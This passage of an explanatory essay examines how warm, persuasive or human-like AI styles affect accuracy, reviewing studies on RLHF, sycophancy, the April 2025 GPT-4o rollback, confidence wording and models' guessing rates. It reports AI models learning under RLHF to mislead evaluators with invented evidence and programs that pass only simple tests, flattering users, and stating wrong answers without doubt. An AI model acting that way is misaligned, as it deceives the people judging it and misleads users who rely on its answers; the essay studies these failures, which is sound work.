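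Both sides seem likely to be partly right, though no one has run these comparisons yet. The neutral control suggests that warmth may not account for the full 7.43 points. But poorly matched data can't explain the harm from warm prompts, and it doesn't explain why accuracy fell after warm training but held up after cold training on the same conversations.

### Rewarding answers that sound right

Developers don't need to ask for a warm or persuasive style to get one, because training on people's ratings can reward it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. In the notation of the value formula, if raters approve answers about as readers accept them, the share they approve is:

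approval = p·a₁ + (1−p)·a₀

Training can raise approval by making more answers right, which is what the developer wants, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises a₀. The developer sees only total approval, so either change looks like progress.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these happens. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to find out whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

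After the training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. Evaluators also believed more of the models' wrong answers about passages. The share they believed rose from 41% to 65% after one version of the training and from 47% to 70% after another. In programming, the share of faulty programs they approved rose by 18 percentage points.

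The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, build consistent arguments for false answers, and write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and friendliness had little to do with this behavior because the evaluators were judging arguments and code.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Even before the training, they misjudged over 40% of the answers, when guessing would have misjudged 50%. With more time they would presumably have caught more errors, but many people probably spend less than three minutes on a chatbot's answer.

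### Training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied models used for persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

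Prompting the model to provide facts and evidence was most effective, shifting people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. Two strategies that rely more on values and personal connection were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

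This evidence is awkward for critics of human-like style, because the most persuasive models gave people large numbers of facts, an approach well suited to a cold, encyclopedic manner. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones that support its case, which could explain the loss of accuracy. However, the researchers had assigned each model a side to argue, so the results don't show how accurate a model is when it is only trying to explain a finding.

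GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which fits the earlier evidence that a chat can make both true and false claims more believable.

### Do people reward flattery?

If users prefer a model that agrees with them, training it on their ratings should make it more sycophantic. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported evidence of this preference in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

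The preference for agreeable answers is weaker in the ratings that developers train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right.

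There were exceptions. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers, people favoured agreement by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favoured disagreement with such claims. So the effect of human ratings may depend a lot on who gives them and what they are asked to judge. Wen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes for one of their training runs.

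Developers also use AI models to rate answers, and well-meant rating criteria can make a trained model more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on criteria that emphasised such values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

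### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, exposing the public to sycophancy on a large scale. Users soon shared examples of the model praising foolish or dangerous plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers overly supportive but disingenuous.

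In a later post, OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automatic test results had looked good and a trial group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

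The standard tests missed the problem, as they did with the warm models in the *Nature* study. Trial users' feedback didn't reveal it either. They liked the update, which was part of the reason for releasing it. But the update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much each one contributed, and it is evidence about flattery more than about factual accuracy.

### Newer models

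The models in these experiments are old. Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 from 2023, and all five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a similar warmth-training experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers usually can't retrain those models freely, and the models' developers may have better ways to combine warmth with accuracy than fine-tuning on a few thousand friendly replies.

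The original results may also depend on which models the researchers chose. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) covers 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, which played characters of varying agreeableness. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy varied widely among them. It was weaker in GPT-OSS 20B and especially strong in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which belong to the same families as three of the five models in the *Nature* study.

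One finding from the *Nature* study reappeared in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), which reports that more sycophantic characters were less accurate when users pressured them in conversation but did about as well as the others on general knowledge. The model apparently still had the knowledge but was less likely to stick to it when someone disagreed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made the widest comparison of fairly recent models, testing 14, including some from early 2026. They sent each model messages that invited it to agree with something it shouldn't. The rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate in every model, but by only 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in the older GPT-4o Mini.

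The Claude models' rates were close to zero, even though Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. The test didn't measure how warm each model sounded or how accurate it was on ordinary questions. Still, the result suggests that a developer can train a model to be friendly without making it agree with users who are wrong.

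## Can a model's wording show how sure it is?

A human-like style can express doubt as well as certainty, so it might help correct the overconfidence it causes. When "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure" match the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, readers get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But models rarely word their answers this way by default. They state most of their wrong answers without a sign of doubt, and some of the best models still guess more than half the time when they can't answer correctly.

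### What readers miss

A model's probabilities contain information that its explanations leave out. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information readers miss. The study tested three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions.

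For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to 100%, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's explanations, but never its probabilities. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated a calibration error for people and for the model:

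calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share that are right|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 60 answers and gets 70% of them right, and is 50% confident in each of another 40 and gets half right. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

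People reading ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination scores were about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, people's calibration error was 14 to 16 points larger than the model's, mainly because people were overconfident. For GPT-4o mini, it was only about 2 points larger, so people's average confidence was much less of a problem, but they were no better at picking out the model's mistakes.

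The overconfidence may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, which made the models look less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full pool of 5,000.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident after reading long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), less confident after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them judge the answers, as their discrimination scores averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

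Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its probabilities warrant. One is that training on people's ratings rewards long, convincing answers. The other is that a model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and the text most likely to follow an answer is text that supports it. If so, a model could give an answer a probability of 46% and then write an explanation that presents it as the only possible one.

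### Matching the words to the probability

The researchers' remedy has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that the answer is right.
2. Choose a phrase that fits this probability.
3. Ask the model for an explanation that begins with the phrase.

In one of their questions, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. Which property do the two carts then share: (A) velocity, (B) kinetic energy, (C) mass or (D) momentum? Suppose the model gives these letters probabilities of 0.56, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.12, with the remaining 0.20 going to other words. The four add up to 0.80, so the model's confidence in A is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 70%.

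For GPT-3.5, the best rule was to say "not sure" when the model's confidence was up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. In the middle range, the reader would see something like "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A, because the carts stick together and move as one," where A is the right answer.

The table shows how much the matched wording helped. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

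| Model | Measure | Model's probabilities | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

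Matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. That is a large gain from changing a few words, but no participant used a model that matched its wording to its confidence. Participants saw all three phrases regardless of the model's probabilities, and the researchers afterward kept only the estimates where the phrase matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. This makes the method look a little better than it is, though GPT-3.5's average discrimination score across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

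The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which one is right. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose a model has learned the wrong physics and gives momentum a probability of 90%. The same three steps now produce "I am sure that the answer is D", which gives the reader more reason to believe a wrong answer than if the model had not stated its confidence.

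Some such mistakes are unavoidable even with good estimates, because one in ten answers given at 90% confidence should be wrong. The harm is greater if the estimates are generally too high. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 90% confidence, where a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good. A reader who accepts them all gets an average value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.40 per answer if 90 are right, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.40 if only 60 are.

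A developer can correct this by testing the model on questions with known answers. If answers to which the model assigns a 90% probability are right 60% of the time, the model should introduce them with "I'm not sure". But this works only if right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. If the model assigns 90% to both equally often, no choice of phrases will separate them. The correction may also fail on a new subject, so phrases tuned on common drugs could mislead people about rare ones.

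Telling a model to sound unsure can also damage the explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a short, unsure explanation of the right answer to the cart question, it wrote that the carts "may have different velocities before and after the collision" and wrongly concluded that the correct answer was D. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite finished explanations in a less certain tone. The rewritten cart explanation kept the physics correct. People's judgments improved about as much as before.

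### Choosing the phrase

A scale of three phrases shows confidence only coarsely, and a finer scale depends on how people interpret its phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different expressions of confidence.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
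| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The order is sensible, but the gaps between phrases are uneven. Even "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" persuaded only 4%, although someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure." A developer who adds the full phrase to every answer as a precaution could lead people to reject many good answers.

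Researchers have since built larger collections of phrases. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model worded the same answer in 50 ways, from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and people then annotated the expressions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) pairs each phrase in such a collection with the range of confidence that readers are likely to hear in it. A model then rewrites its answer to fit the chosen phrases without changing the meaning. But a group of language models estimated those ranges, and people may hear the phrases differently.

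A phrase doesn't have one fixed meaning. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with several AI agents. They saw the question and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. They could either rely on the agent and win or lose points, or say they would look the answer up later and score zero.

In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases. One agent was otherwise very confident, and the other was hesitant. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the hesitant agent. They seem to interpret a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" relative to how confident the speaker usually sounds. People also relied on moderate phrases more in mathematics (58.5%) than in law (49.6%).

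A developer would therefore have to test phrases in the same mix that the model will use. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw a mix of phrases that didn't track the model's confidence, so people might read the phrases differently if a model consistently matched them to its confidence. They might also learn how often the model is right when it says "fairly sure", but as with an adviser's track record, they would need to find out which answers were right.

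### Does a warm greeting change the meaning?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on the same expression of confidence when it comes from a warmer agent. Another 50 people played with two agents that were identical except that one began half its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!" The greetings raised perceived warmth by 33% and perceived competence by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%.

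The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, reporting that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. That figure comes from comparing people who formed different impressions of the agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of a greeting. People who thought highly of the agent may have been more willing to rely on it anyway.

Greetings had little effect, even though the players couldn't see the answers and had almost nothing but the wording to go on. Expressions of confidence mattered far more in the experiment with the confident and hesitant agents, where players relied on the hesitant agent's least certain phrases about 10% of the time and the confident agent's most certain ones about 95% of the time. So a friendly model can probably still express doubt effectively, at least if the friendliness is only a greeting. Reassurance throughout an answer might make expressions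 of doubt less effective, but this experiment didn't test that.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

People can express doubt as a fact about themselves or about the evidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a study in which 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also had help from an AI search engine that got four questions right and four wrong. Its answers were adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023.

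In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that" in one group and "It's not clear, but it seems like" in the other. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The table gives their estimates of how often people got the questions right.

| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
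|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubts | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubts | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person doubts | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person doubts significantly improved people's accuracy overall. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong, where the share of people who went along with it fell from 67% to 52%. Accuracy didn't fall on questions the AI got right, so the more human phrasing reduced overreliance without adding underreliance. But the difference between the two kinds of doubt could be due to chance, and the researchers hadn't planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately.

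The random doubts probably helped people choose correctly by making them check the answers. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Steyvers and colleagues' participants got better at judging the model but not at answering the questions, perhaps because they had to rely on their own knowledge and the model's reply.

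The two kinds of doubt also seem to have had different effects. People in the impersonal group agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the unhedged ones. In the first-person group, the difference was smaller (73% against 80%) and could have been chance. First-person doubts apparently made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. People in that group also had less desire to use it again, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, while impersonal doubts had no such effect.

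In this experiment general wariness was useful, because half the answers were wrong and the hedges were random. If a model's hedges matched how likely its answers were to be wrong, readers would do better to distrust the hedged answers and trust the rest, and impersonal wording might work better for that. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The participants' comments suggest why the wording matters. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the doubt on the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. When a model reports research, "I'm not sure velarin prevents a second stroke" could mean that the trials of this imaginary drug disagree or that the model may have misremembered them. A reader should wait for more trials in the first case and look up the existing ones in the second. "The trials disagree,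 and I may have missed a recent one" expresses both kinds of doubt, and the second is hard to express without "I".

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues generally that models need to express doubt in some of the ways people do if readers are to understand and trust it. Kim and colleagues' results give this some support. They also found that expressing doubt in the first person didn't make the system seem more human-like.

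### How models hedge by default

For a model's wording to be honest in ordinary use, the model must choose the right hedges itself. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examines the hedges that models use without being asked. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others, so a hedge was a real warning. But about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56.

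Many of the unmarked errors came from questions that left something out, such as which person or place the user meant. To answer these questions, the model had to guess the missing part, and 52.0% of its answers were wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing information or said what the model had assumed. A sentence such as "I'm assuming you mean the Paris in Texas" would tell the reader what to check without the model having to give a probability.

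Earlier work supports this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that models are often overconfident, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that they tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. In one study it cites, models asked to state their confidence as a number gave 94% on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore be less informative than reading its probabilities, which ordinary users usually can't do. The review also describes a fine-tuning method that developers can use to make a model's hedges match its confidence better.

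Users may be less willing to return to a model that expresses doubt. In Zhou and colleagues' game, 74% of players were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with 40% for the hesitant one. Kim and colleagues likewise found that people wanted to use the system less when it expressed doubt in the first person, even though this made them more accurate. A company that judges its model's wording by how many users come back could remove the expressions of doubt that help users avoid mistakes.

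### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The plainest expression of doubt is "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models use it when they should. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

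guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

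Developers can change this quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean the problem got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

A model can also have a high guessing rate but give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partial or missing. Its guessing rate must then be around 12 ÷ 21, or 57%.

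An imaginary, more cautious model that gets 40% right and guesses on only 4% of the rest would give about 2.4 wrong answers per 100 questions. For a reader who accepts every answer, Fable is worth more than this model if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds (0.67 against 0.38), but less if it subtracts five times as much (0.19 against 0.28). A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%.

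How a test is scored affects whether a model guesses. On an ordinary exam, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model trained for high marks should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

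### Developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules asking their models to use honest wording. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Claude may phrase things compassionately, but it shouldn't flatter people or mislead them to spare their feelings.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic and to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages both hedging everything and hedging nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong guesses all rank below "I don't know", however the model worded them, so having such a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

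### Doubts, sources and independent checks

An expression of doubt takes almost no effort to read, but the reader has to trust that it is accurate. A link to a source lets the reader check the claim. Biswas and Lin cite evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when the source barely supports the claim.

Kim and colleagues' search engine gave links in every version, yet people whose answers came with no expression of doubt still agreed with two thirds of the wrong ones. Participants opened a link for about a third of the questions. One wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer." The people without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, did best on the questions it got wrong and took less time per question. They would probably have lost that advantage with a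 more accurate AI, since they did worse than the other groups on the questions it got right.

Few people have time to check every answer, so a model's hedges are most useful when they help people choose which ones to check, which a general disclaimer can't do. The model in an earlier example gave ten wrong answers out of 100 and sounded unsure of 20, including eight of the wrong ones. Someone who checks 20 answers at random will find two mistakes on average, but someone who checks the 20 unsure ones will find eight.

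The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* would help much less. Its figures imply that, of every 100 answers, about 44 were wrong and 17 were hedged. Checking the 17 hedged answers would catch about 11 mistakes, compared with seven or eight in a random 17, and miss the other 33.

Some findings can be checked in a way that makes the model's confidence irrelevant. Readers don't need to know how sure Claude was of its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code. A chatbot's English explanation of the proof has no such certificate, so readers still need the chatbot to say which parts may be wrong.
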